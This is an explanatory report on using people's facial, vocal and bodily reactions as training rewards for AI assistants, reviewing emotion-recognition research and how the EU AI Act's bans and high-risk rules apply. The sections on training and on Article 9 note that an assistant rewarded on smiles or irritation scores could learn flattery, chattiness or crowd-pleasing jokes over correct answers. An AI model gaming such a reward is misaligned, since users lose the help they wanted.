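Later studies of small-scale societies have weakened the case Ekman built in New Guinea. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. On the Trobriand Islands, people took the wide-eyed face that Westerners associate with fear as a sign that someone intended to attack.

The most ambitious study on the other side, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and co-authors, 2020), used 6 million videos from 144 countries. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) explains that people first watched clips and labelled the expressions in 28 categories. They had no training or definitions, because the aim was to capture how an average person would see each face. A neural network learned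 to imitate these labels, and a second network classified what was happening in each video, such as a wedding or a sporting event.

The researchers then looked at which expressions went with which events. Expressions that people associate with awe were more common in videos of fireworks, triumph in videos of sporting events, and amusement in videos of practical jokes. They found that 70% of these associations were shared across 12 regions of the world. The second network might have used the faces to identify the events, which would have made the result circular. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on 3 million other videos, identifying events only from titles and descriptions, and the result held.

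This is strong evidence that people's faces follow similar patterns in similar situations, but it does not show what those people felt. Nobody asked the people in the videos about their feelings, and a guest at a wedding may smile because there is a camera. The 70% describes how similar the pattern is from place to place, not accuracy, and even a weak pattern can be similar everywhere. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* adds that all the people who labelled faces for the network were English speakers in India. In the same article, Barrett calls the study "absolutely a step forward" but says it would be premature to use such information to judge people.

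*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* compares faces with feelings, using 45,231 recordings of people in North America, Europe and Japan who reacted to videos and reported their own emotions. Their faces predicted at least 12 distinct dimensions of what they said they felt, twice as many as the six emotions on the traditional list. This is the best support for the Cowen and Keltner view, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that faces reveal almost nothing. But people in Japan displayed similar feelings with a different intensity.

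*Publication in iScience* (Brooks, 2024), on Hume AI's website, presents the company's own study, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*. The study identified 28 dimensions of facial expression in six countries. Twelve had the same meaning in all six, four more came very close, and another five were consistent but not statistically significant in Ethiopia. Because the study concerns the meanings that people attach to expressions, a company can use it directly to learn how a face will strike an observer, but would need a further step to infer whether a customer is satisfied.

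### Voices

The gap between how someone feels and how they come across is especially wide for the voice. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained one model on audio and two on transcripts from part of a collection of more than 150,000 podcast clips, using emotion ratings from outside observers. They then tested the models on 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. The ratings covered *valence*, how negative or positive the feeling is, and *activation*, how calm or excited the person is.

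The results use a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is none. For activation, or how excited a speaker is, the audio model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings of the monologues but only 0.03 against the speakers' own, so its estimates had almost no relation to how excited the speakers said they felt. For valence, it scored 0.26 against the speakers' ratings, and the transcript models scored slightly over 0.3.

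A better model would not solve this problem, because even one that imitated the human observers perfectly would repeat their mistakes. The observers' ratings showed no agreement with the speakers' own ratings for activation, and agreement of only about 0.3 for valence. Agreement was much higher in a second collection of recordings (0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence), but those speakers were acting and rated themselves later while watching the footage, so they were judging themselves partly from the outside. El-Tawil and colleagues know of no other audio collections with such self-ratings, and say that large collections typically have only observers' labels.

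The models did far better when the subject mattered to the speaker. Agreement on valence reached 0.8 for the monologues that a language model judged most personally significant, but was close to zero for those it judged least significant. Most requests to an assistant presumably fall near the insignificant end. Someone whose spreadsheet formula has failed is annoyed, but the problem matters less to them than a divorce would.

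The results also cast some doubt on Hume AI's argument that tone carries information a transcript loses. Tone was clearly better than words for predicting how excited a speaker would sound to others, but words did at least as well for predicting whether the speaker felt good or bad, which is closer to what training needs. El-Tawil and colleagues did not test a model that used both, which might do better than either alone.

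### Bodies and brains

Few people can control their heartbeat, but measuring the body directly may not reliably identify emotions either. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, combined 202 laboratory studies of the *autonomic nervous system*, which regulates functions such as heart rate, breathing and sweating. If each emotion had a bodily "fingerprint", anger should produce a different pattern from fear. The body clearly reacted to emotion, with increases in 59% of the measures, but the patterns did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and responses varied a great deal within each emotion. Barrett is one of the study's senior authors, and the result fits her theory.

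*Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* summarizes psychologist Sylvia Kreibig's earlier review of 134 studies, most of which found that heart rate rose in anger and the variation between heartbeats fell. This is compatible with the previous finding, because anger can usually raise the heart rate without a raised heart rate meaning anger. Similarly, pleased users can smile more even if most smiles come from users who aren't pleased.

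Individual studies report patterns of brain activity that distinguish anger from sadness or fear, but Barrett and colleagues note that the patterns differ from study to study.

For training, it matters more whether bodily signals separate pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones, a question Siegel and colleagues deliberately left out. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* describes older research in which heart rate and facial muscle activity tracked valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is), while sweating and pupil size tracked arousal, which is much the same as activation. So the failure to find fingerprints for anger and fear does not rule out a useful reward signal. But sweating alone would be a dangerous reward signal, because a delighted user and a furious user would get similar scores.

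### What newer AI models can do

Large multimodal models, which process text, images, audio and video together, have improved at emotion tests. The 2025 survey *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* found that general-purpose models still trailed specialized ones, and that training them on emotion data narrowed the gap. Emotion-LLaMA, a model adapted for emotion recognition, correctly classified 59% of the clips in a test called DFEW before training on that collection and 77% afterward.

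DFEW consists of film clips labeled by people who watched them. Nobody asked the actors what they felt, and their answers would have mattered little because they were acting. Models newer than those in the survey have very likely scored higher, but a higher score means only that a model agrees more closely with viewers.

El-Tawil and colleagues provide the more relevant test, although they gave language models only transcripts. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B scored 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for activation when compared with the speakers' own ratings of the monologues. It roughly matched the best specialized models on valence without special training for the task. General ability evidently helps a model understand what people say about their lives, but it cannot help the model detect a feeling that left no sign in the recording.

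### When errors differ between groups

Some people's feelings are harder to read than others', depending on their culture and health. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* reports that people in East Asian cultures are often significantly less accurate than Westerners at recognizing the standard expressions of fear, surprise, anger and disgust. A broad smile that suggests competence in Western societies can suggest naivety or untrustworthiness in Eastern ones, so a designer who gives every smile a positive score is making a cultural assumption.

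Illness can also have a large effect on facial expression. *Emotional facial expression in women recovered from anorexia nervosa* counted people's positive expressions as they watched an amusing film clip. The 49 participants with anorexia averaged 4.0, compared with 11.0 for the 53 healthy participants and 8.6 for 21 who had recovered. Some of the gap may come from differences in how much the groups enjoyed the film, but a system that only counts smiles can't distinguish enjoyment from expressiveness.

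A network can pass a standard fairness test and still systematically misread one group, if the observers whose labels it learned from made the same mistake. Cowen and Prasad found that their network performed consistently across demographic groups and was "not measurably biased". They tested it on the 16 expressions it recognized best, against labels much like those it had learned from, so the result shows that it imitates observers about equally well for every group in the test.

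### What training needs

A reward only has to be higher, on average, for replies that users approve of, so it can work without identifying the right emotion. Cui and colleagues' taxi experiment relied on this principle. The dispute about whether anger has a distinctive facial expression therefore matters less in training AI than in a courtroom. Approval is also easier to check than emotion, since a developer can ask people whether they liked an answer.

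In the smile example, if a new version of the answer pleased 30% of users instead of 20%, the share who smile would rise only from 14% to 16%. With 100 users for each version, chance differences of about five percentage points are normal, so the improvement would be too small to distinguish from chance. With about 2,500 users for each, it would be twice the typical chance difference, a common minimum for taking a result seriously. A popular assistant could have that many conversations in minutes. Asking users directly would require only about 150 for each version, but most users ignore surveys.

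Large numbers help only with errors that are random. One way to write the signal from a single user is

s = a + bv + e

Here s is the signal, such as the strength of a smile, and v is how much the user approves of the reply. The term a is how much this person smiles whatever the reply, b is how strongly their smile responds to approval, and e is random error, which averages out to zero over many users. If training compares replies given to similar users, differences in a cancel and do little harm, but differences in b still give more weight to people whose faces respond strongly.

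This can make training choose the wrong behaviour. Suppose that half of an assistant's users are expressive and smile at the rates used so far, 30% when pleased and 10% otherwise. The other half are reserved and smile half as often in both cases. The expressive users tend to like chatty answers and the reserved users prefer terse ones:

| Style of answer | Expressive users pleased | Reserved users pleased | All users pleased | All users smiling |
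|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty | 40% | 20% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Terse | 20% | 50% | 35% | 12.0% |

In this example, terse answers please more people, but chatty answers get more smiles. A system trained on smiles would become chattier, and data from another million users would only make it more confident. Measuring each person's expression against their usual one, as Jaques and colleagues did for sketches, removes differences in a but not in b, so the system would still become chattier. The numbers are invented, but the findings from Japan and from people with anorexia suggest that such differences exist.

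Errors can also depend on the reply. The judo fighters smiled when they had an audience, and Jaques and colleagues' viewers smiled at the idea of an AI drawing. An assistant that tells a joke while getting the answer wrong may make almost everyone smile. Averaging over many users doesn't remove this error either, and training makes it worse by steering the assistant towards whatever produces these smiles.

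A developer can look for both problems by asking a sample of users, including people from different cultures and people with conditions that affect expression, whether they liked the answers, and comparing their replies with the signal. In the smile example, each direct reply carries about 17 times as much information as a face, so with a large enough sample, it might be worth training on the replies alone.

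## What does the EU's ban at work and in schools cover, and does it reach training?

The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education probably covers a company that reads its own employees' expressions to train an assistant, but it does not stop the company from selling that assistant. Neither the ban nor the chapter on it in the European Commission's guidance discusses training a model on people's reactions, so applying the ban to training requires reasoning from its wording and purpose.

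### The text and its reasons

Article 5(1)(f) forbids anyone to place on the market, put into service "for this specific purpose" or use "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" in the workplace or in education institutions. The only exception is for systems intended "for medical or safety reasons".

The Future of Privacy Forum reads the ban alongside two of the Act's definitions. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data. Article 3(34) defines biometric data, such as an image of a face, as "personal data resulting from specific technical processing" of someone's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics".

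The Act's *recitals*, the numbered reasons that precede its articles, help courts interpret it. Recital 18 gives examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, satisfaction and amusement. The developer of an assistant would most like to measure satisfaction. The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes the "mere detection of readily apparent expressions", such as a smile or a raised voice, unless someone uses the detection to identify or infer emotions.

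Recital 44 gives "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition as a reason for the ban, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person varies. It lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which correspond to three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set for inferring an emotion from a face. It also cites discrimination, intrusion into people's rights, and the imbalance of power at work and in education.

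The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Data protection authorities and civil society groups called for a general ban on emotion recognition, and in 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban that covered workplaces.

Critics of the recital worry that the ban will lose its justification if the technology improves. Kupiec replies in *Teaching without emotions* that the ban's main purpose is to limit the power of institutions over individuals, which would still apply if detectors were perfectly accurate. The choice between these reasons matters for training because random errors average out there, which weakens the scientific objection but not the objection to an employer watching its staff's faces.

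### When the ban applies

The Commission says the ban applies only when four conditions all hold: (1) someone markets the system, puts it into service or uses it; (2) the system infers emotions; (3) it does so at work or in education; and (4) no medical or safety reason applies.

The ban on "use" applies to *deployers*, the organisations that use a system professionally, as well as to the *providers* that develop it. The Commission interprets "use" broadly, to include building the system into a larger process at any time after it is released or put into service. An employer that uses a system for emotion recognition at work is bound by the ban even if the supplier's contract forbids that use. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a company can break the ban with a detector that it never sells.

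Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but the Commission limits the ban to systems that use it. It takes this limit from Article 3(39), to keep the ban consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. Without the limit, the ban would arguably cover software that infers an employee's mood from the wording of an email. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the limit applies. The Future of Privacy Forum questions whether the ban covers many emotion detectors at all, because another recital ties the Act's concept of biometric data to the GDPR's narrower one.

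The Commission interprets "workplace" to include home offices, cars and video calls, and reads the ban as protecting contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Education includes private schools, vocational training, online courses and admissions tests.

Its examples show how much the answer depends on who is being watched and what the system concludes:

| Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
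|---|---|
| Counting how often a news presenter smiles | Concluding from a frown that an employee is unhappy |
| Inferring mood from the words of a text | Inferring mood from typing rhythm |
| Tracking the anger of a call centre's customers | Tracking the anger of its staff |
| Detecting that a pilot or driver is tired | Measuring office workers' boredom |
| Following a student's eyes during an online exam to detect cheating | Using the same software to detect anxiety |
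| A language app that somebody chooses to use | The same app when a school requires it |

Some of these distinctions are uncertain. Stress, like fatigue, has both physical and mental symptoms, and the Act does not classify it. Wolters Kluwer infers that the Commission regards it as an emotion, since the guidelines reject general stress monitoring at work. A headband that detects tiredness from brain waves could therefore fall outside the ban while a similar one that detects stress falls within it. This implies that rewarding a model in training for keeping a driver alert carries less legal risk than rewarding it for keeping the driver calm.

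### Intentions and secondary functions

The definition in Article 3(39) covers "emotions or intentions", but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban seems to leave out intentions, such as when software detects from an employee's face that they intend to resign. It also reports that the Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban does cover intentions. Wolters Kluwer and Kupiec agree with the Dutch authority, as does the Commission, which refers to "emotions or intentions" when it explains the ban.

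The wording favours the narrow reading, because the legislators wrote "emotions or intentions" in the definition but only "emotions" in the ban. But it would make the ban easy to avoid. A tutoring company could stop predicting that a pupil is frustrated and start predicting, from the same face, that the pupil is about to give up. A developer who relied on this difference would risk a court agreeing with the Commission's broader reading.

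The Future of Privacy Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that also estimates the speakers' moods. The phrase "AI systems to infer emotions" could mean systems made for that purpose or any system used that way. The Commission's exam example supports the broader meaning, because software that mainly looks for cheating falls under the ban if it also detects anxiety.

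The Commission is more lenient when a system captures workers only incidentally. For example, cameras that look for aggression in a football crowd will inevitably capture some security guards. Because the main aim of such systems is not to assess staff, the Commission leaves them outside the ban if the operator takes precautions and the guards suffer no harm. A company that deliberately collects employees' reactions as training data could not use this argument.

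### Medical and safety reasons

The Commission reads the medical exception narrowly. Therapeutic uses require a certified medical device, and monitoring general wellbeing does not qualify, so an employer may not use AI to look for burnout or depression in its staff. An employer may use emotion recognition to help an autistic employee understand colleagues. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft. Measuring anxiety could be acceptable where workers handle dangerous chemicals, if no less intrusive method would work.

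Neither reason fits the training of an ordinary assistant. In its guidance, which is not part of the Act, the Commission also says that employers and educators may not use data collected under the exception for any other purpose. This leaves a company little room to take safety data, for example from headsets worn in a chemical plant, and turn it into rewards for training AI.

### Fines and enforcement

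The maximum fine for a violation is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Anyone may complain to the authorities, which can also act on their own initiative.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as "highly fragmented and decentralized", since each member state designates its own authorities. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, centralizes part of that enforcement. The Commission's AI Office now has sole authority, with some exceptions, over providers whose systems run on general-purpose models that they developed themselves. A large AI company that used such a system to read its own testers' emotions would therefore deal with the AI Office, while an employer that bought the system would usually deal with a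 national authority.

The same regulation added new bans, including one on AI-generated intimate images, but left Article 5(1)(f) and both definitions unchanged. The Future of Privacy Forum points to the Budapest Bank case of 2022 as a precedent. The Hungarian data protection authority decided that case under the GDPR, before the AI Act existed, so the decision shows how a regulator thinks about emotion recognition at work but does not interpret the ban.

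### Is computing a reward a banned use?

Suppose a software company in Dublin asks its staff to test an unreleased voice assistant while a camera films their faces. A detector bought from another firm estimates how likely each tester is to be happy, angry or sad. A formula like the one Pollak and colleagues used for their drone then turns these probabilities into a reward.

Under the text of the ban, a system that estimates the probability that an employee is angry is inferring an emotion. Because the detector is already on the market, running it on staff is a use of it under the Commission's guidance. Whether the ban still applies when the company wants the estimate only for training can only be inferred.

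The company could argue that it has no interest in how any tester feels, and the Commission's guidance gives this some support. The Commission lets a call centre use emotion recognition to coach its staff, provided that the results are not shared with human resources and do not affect the working relationship. It also allows emotion recognition in role-play exercises for trainee actors and teachers if the results cannot influence their evaluation. Kupiec derives the general principle that, in education, the ban applies only where the output can affect the learner's legal or factual situation. If the same principle holds at work, the ban might not cover a reward that goes straight into training with no name attached.

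The case for applying the ban is stronger. Article 5(1)(f) forbids the inference itself and sets no condition on what is done with it afterwards. In the coaching and role-play examples, the people whose emotions the system reads also learn something, whereas the Dublin testers would be supplying data for a product. The Commission also rejects some uses with benign aims, such as monitoring the emotional tone of video calls to prevent conflict within a team.

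The neighbouring ban, in Article 5(1)(g), supports the same reading. It covers systems that use biometric data to sort people by characteristics such as race or religion, but it expressly exempts "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets". Labelling is a normal step in preparing training data. The emotion ban has no such exemption, which suggests that the legislators did not mean to exempt this work, although they may simply not have thought about training on emotions.

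The testers' consent would not solve the problem either, because Article 5(1)(f) has no exception for consent. That makes sense if the aim is to protect people who find it hard to refuse their employer. By contrast, the ban on intimate images that the European Union added in 2026 applies only when the person shown has not consented.

### What if no emotion has a name?

The company might instead train a network to convert facial movements directly into a number without naming an emotion, as Cui and colleagues did in their taxi experiment.

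Its best argument would be that the network draws a conclusion about the assistant, not the tester. Cui and colleagues' network, for example, estimated what had happened to the taxi. Recital 18 permits detecting a smile, and the Commission does not object to a broadcaster counting its presenters' smiles. If the system measures smiles without inferring happiness from them, the ban may not cover it.

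However, a tester's face reveals something about an answer only because the tester reacts to it. The recital lists satisfaction as an emotion, so a score that estimates a tester's satisfaction is estimating an emotion, even if the engineers call it "reward". The Commission has said that a company cannot avoid the ban by calling anger an attitude. Wolters Kluwer warns that developers may use the smile exclusion as an "escape" route, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, raised the same risk with the Dutch authority.

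The answer probably depends on what the network learned to predict. If it was trained on faces paired with people's reports of how satisfied they felt, it infers satisfaction. The company has a better case if the faces were paired with events such as a crash, but a side task of predicting whether gestures are positive or negative, like the one Cui and colleagues used, would weaken that case.

The hardest case is a rule that gives the assistant one point for every smile. The software only detects smiles. The designer made the inference from smiling to pleasure once, when writing the rule. A regulator could reply that the company is using smile detection to infer emotions, as Recital 18 describes. The broadcaster example doesn't help the company much, because a broadcaster may want smiling presenters whatever they feel, while the assistant's developer values a smile only as a sign that the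 tester liked the answer.

### Raters, staff and pupils

Under the Commission's guidance, a paid rater who works from home through a contractor is in a workplace. The company may ask the rater which of two answers is better and train on the reply. If it also films the rater and uses software to infer pleasure or irritation, it very probably breaks the ban, though this conclusion is an inference.

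Protection is less certain for a person who attends one filmed session only to react. They are like a member of a test audience, with no manager or career at stake. However, the Commission's definition of a workplace includes volunteers and covers tasks that people do for any organisation they are "affiliated to". One afternoon in a studio may not amount to affiliation. Someone who depends on weekly sessions for an income has a much stronger claim to protection.

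The ban does not protect raters while they label other people's expressions by hand, because no AI system is inferring the raters' own emotions. If somebody later uses a detector trained on those labels on employees or pupils, that use can still break the ban.

Whether the ban applies also depends on location. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines how the Act applies to systems that companies use only internally. The Act covers deployers based in the EU, as well as foreign companies when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". In affect-based training, the detector's output is the emotion score. An American company that films raters in Kenya and trains its model in the United States uses the scores outside the EU, even if it later sells the finished assistant there. The ban probably does not apply to that company, but it may apply if engineers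 in its Paris office work with the scores. A company established in the EU could not avoid the ban simply by hiring raters abroad.

Ordinary products create another problem because people use the same voice assistant at home, at work and at school. The Commission recognises that the provider of a general-purpose system may not know where its customers will use it, but expects the provider to exclude banned uses in its terms and to act when it learns of misuse. That seems fair to a provider that only supplies a tool. But a provider that collects everybody's voices and computes the rewards itself is also a deployer, and it would find it harder to claim that it didn't know where people were using the system. It can leave out business and school accounts, but excluding personal accounts used at work would be more difficult.

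Call centres need a similar separation. A company may use a caller's irritation as a training signal without breaking this ban, though other rules apply to customers. It may not do the same with the employee's, so it would have to remove the employee's voice before analysing the call.

Going by the Commission's example of a language app, the ban applies to an emotion-reading tutor if a school requires it, but not if a teenager chooses to use it at home. The ban also covers using emotion recognition to infer pupils' interest or attention, so a European school could not use tutoring software that adjusts its pace to the mood on a child's face. Under the Commission's guidance, the ban does not cover a tutor that learns from typed complaints.

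A tutoring company might argue that it uses pupils' expressions only to improve the next version of its tutor, so they cannot affect the pupils' grades. Kupiec's principle makes this argument stronger in education than at work. The argument fails if the tutor also responds to the emotions it infers during the lesson, because the inference then affects what the pupil is taught. Even if the company used the expressions only for training, it would be relying on a limit that the Act's text does not contain.

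### What the research exclusions leave open

The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts any system developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system before it reaches the market or enters service. Article 2(8)'s exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and developers must still obey other EU laws, including data protection law.

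Article 2(6) clearly suits an academic experiment like the one with the simulated taxi, because the network had no use outside the study. It is a poor fit for a company's product team, since Recital 25 treats "product-oriented research" separately and exempts it only until the product is released or first put into service. This suggests that Article 2(6) is not meant for such research. A university could lose the exclusion if it made students use an experimental emotion-reading tutor for a real course, because the tutor would then be teaching them as well as serving research.

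Product teams therefore depend on Article 2(8), which gives them a serious argument. The Commission says developers may experiment before release even with manipulative techniques that the Act bans in finished products. The Dublin company's assistant is unreleased, and filming testers to train it is plainly development. On this reading, the ban would not apply to any affect-based training before release, even when the people on camera are employees.

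The argument is weak because two AI systems are involved. The assistant is still under development, but the detector is a finished product that the company bought and is using on its staff. The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers work on a system before that system's own release, so the assistant's exclusion should not extend to the detector. This is an inference from the wording, and probably the best argument that the ban reaches training.

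A detector that the company built itself is harder to classify. While engineers are testing whether it works, it is under development. Once it scores raters every day, the company has arguably put it into service for its own use. Pistillo calls the Act's application to internal systems an open question, but concludes that internal use generally triggers the Act and that the research leading up to it does not. The company could argue that the detector is only a tool for developing the assistant and is never put into service. Neither the Act nor the guidance specifies where development ends in such a case.

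The limit on real-world testing removes the easiest way to avoid the ban. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. In the Commission's example, a town that wants to try facial recognition in the street during carnival must comply with the Act even though everyone taking part has volunteered, unless it uses one of the Act's special testing schemes. Trying out an emotion-reading assistant in a working office, or an emotion-reading tutor in a classroom, is similar. The scheme for testing high-risk systems would not exempt these trials from the ban, because it applies "without prejudice to the prohibitions under Article 5". A session in a studio is closer to a laboratory test. A rater's daily work is somewhere in between, because the assistant is being tested while the rater does a real job.

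After release, a company can no longer call its work on that version pre-market development, but it can say that it is developing the next one. For example, the released assistant might only store employees' speech, and the company might later run an unreleased emotion detector over the recordings to train the next version. No marketed product would have inferred an emotion, and nobody would be testing the next version in an office. This is the most plausible way for a company to train on workers' emotions without breaking the ban, although a regulator could still treat the detector as a system in service. The company would also need a lawful basis for keeping and reusing the recordings.

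Selling the finished assistant does not place an emotion-inferring system on the market if the assistant works only with text and contains no detector. Article 5(1)(f) applies to the system that makes the inference and has no rule about models trained on that system's output. The Dublin company could therefore face a fine for reading its testers' faces, but this ban would not stop it from selling the assistant it trained on the results.

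## What must a company do before reading consumers' emotions in the EU?

Outside work and education, a company may use AI to read people's emotions in the EU, but since 2 August 2026 it has had to tell them. From 2 December 2027, the system must also meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Neither rule has a general exception for companies that read emotions only to train AI.

### What counts as high-risk

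Point 1(c) of Annex III of the Act lists AI systems intended for emotion recognition as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeats the scientific objections that Recital 44 gives for the ban at work and in schools. For consumer uses, the Act responds to the same objections with safeguards rather than a ban, probably because a customer can usually close an app. The draft also stresses that a high-risk use can still be unlawful under other laws, including data protection law.

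One of the Commission's examples comes close to affect-based training. A system for the gaming industry tracks players' posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gaze to infer excitement, anger, frustration and amusement, so that the maker can see which parts of the game need improvement. The Commission classifies this system as high-risk, even though the inferred emotions are used only to improve the product and don't affect how the game treats the player being watched. A detector that supplies rewards for training does much the same, except that a program makes the improvements.

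In another example, a system uses the same four measurements to detect when a driver is falling asleep. It is not high-risk under point 1(c) because drowsiness is a physical state.

The draft's other high-risk examples are:

- call-centre software that judges customers' satisfaction from their tone, pitch and volume, whether to produce statistics or to pass angry callers to a person
- a smartwatch that uses signals such as voice and heart rate to tell whether its wearer is sad, curious, happy or bored, and suggests ways to feel better
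- cameras that watch the mood of a concert audience so that guards can go where it is turning aggressive
- police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture".

The call-centre example matters for training because it shows that a company cannot avoid the rules by using the results only in aggregate. Under the draft, it also makes no difference whether the software is meant to identify the customer. This conflicts with an argument raised by the Future of Privacy Forum that the Act might cover only data that can identify someone. The rules also apply to the smartwatch maker even if only the wearer sees the results.

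AI companions that work through text are not on the high-risk list, but a companion that infers emotions from voice or video calls may be. (The draft cites point 1(b) here, which concerns biometric categorisation, but presumably means 1(c).)

These guidelines are not binding, and the Commission had apparently not published a final version by early December 2026. The consultation closed on 23 June according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), but on 23 July according to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software. Secure Privacy expects the final version by the end of the year. The Commission's finished guidelines on transparency refer readers to the high-risk guidelines for the meaning of emotion recognition.

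### A voice model that happens to hear emotion

A model trained on many speech recordings may learn to distinguish a cheerful voice from a strained one even if its developer did not intend this. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that whether such a model is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's draft, a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose does not include a use listed there.

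A company that sells a voice model for dictation and conversation, and makes no claims about emotion, therefore has no high-risk duties under point 1(c). If a customer turns the model into an irritation detector, the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and takes on a provider's duties. This reasoning does not cover Hume AI, which advertises that it measures emotional expression.

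Training complicates the question of a system's purpose, because technical documentation also counts as evidence. If a company's brochure never mentions feelings but its engineers' documents describe a reward for noticing frustration in the user's voice, a regulator could use those documents to show that the company intended the system to recognise emotions. The company would have a much better case if it rewarded only correct answers and sensitivity to tone emerged as a side effect.

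A company might also sell a general voice model while using it internally to score its customers' irritation. The purpose of the internal use is emotion recognition, so describing the model as general in a sales brochure would probably not help. The company could argue that the scoring is only part of developing its next model, but that argument has the same weaknesses here as under the workplace ban.

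### Why the exemption rarely helps

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system listed in Annex III if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The idea is that such systems do not materially influence decisions.

On that reasoning, affect-based training looks like a good candidate, because the reward changes a model's parameters and nobody decides anything about the customer whose voice produced it. But under the draft, the four conditions are exhaustive and interpreted narrowly, so a provider cannot simply argue that its system is harmless. A reward is also a score, and the draft says that software that scores or ranks its input is unlikely to qualify as performing a narrow procedural task.

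The exemption never covers a system that performs *profiling*, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences or behaviour. Biometric data is personal data by definition, and estimating whether a customer is annoyed is an evaluation of that customer, so almost every emotion detector seems to perform profiling. A tool simple enough to qualify for the exemption, such as one that removes duplicate recordings, would not recognise emotions. Splitting a detector into several harmless-looking modules does not make it exempt, because the assessment under the draft covers the combined system.

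Secure Privacy notes that a provider whose claim succeeds must still document its assessment and register the system in a public database.

### The duties that affect training

A company that builds a detector to score customers' irritation and then trains a voice assistant on the scores is both the provider and the deployer of the detector. The Act's high-risk duties apply to the detector, but not to the assistant if it does not infer emotions itself. The Act therefore regulates the quality of the detector much more closely than what the assistant learns from the scores.

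The data rules in Article 10 are the most demanding here. The provider must examine where its data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collecting it. It must also state its assumptions about what the data measures. If observers labelled the recordings, the detector learns how irritated people sound to observers rather than how they feel. A provider that calls the result "customer satisfaction" would have to defend that assumption.

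The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the company will use the detector on, and suit the place and setting where it will be used. A detector trained on American podcasts might fail this test in a Finnish banking app. The EU's 2026 amendments let providers and deployers process special category data, such as health data, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A company could use this provision to check whether its detector misreads people with conditions that affect their expressions, but not to use the same health data to make the assistant more pleasing.

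Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the detector's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks to children. Since this detector supplies rewards to the assistant, a serious analysis would include behavior the assistant might learn from them, such as flattering customers instead of solving their problems. But the Act does not specify how far beyond the detector the analysis must go.

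Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. This is hard to apply to training, because nobody can approve millions of rewards one by one. A workable approach would be to compare a sample of the system's scores with what customers say when asked, and to halt training when the two diverge.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. A provider could argue that modest accuracy is appropriate for training, but errors that consistently favour one group would be harder to defend. The article also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to guard against *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. For example, the detector might keep learning from customers' conversations with the assistant. If it labels politeness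 as pleasure, the assistant will learn to elicit politeness, which will then become more common in the detector's inputs.

The provider must also write technical documentation before release and build automatic logging into the detector. Before putting the detector into service, the provider must register it in the EU's database and complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the requirements. For biometric systems, Article 43 lets providers do this check themselves only if they have fully applied official technical standards or their equivalent. Otherwise, an independent body must do it. Substantial changes require a new assessment, except for changes from continued learning that the provider planned and documented in advance. A company that expects to retrain its detector every month has good reason to describe the retraining in its documentation for the first assessment.

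### The postponed dates

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

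The European Union said the delay happened mainly because technical standards and the national bodies needed to apply the rules were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the others. If those are not ready by December 2027, providers of emotion detectors may need an independent assessment.

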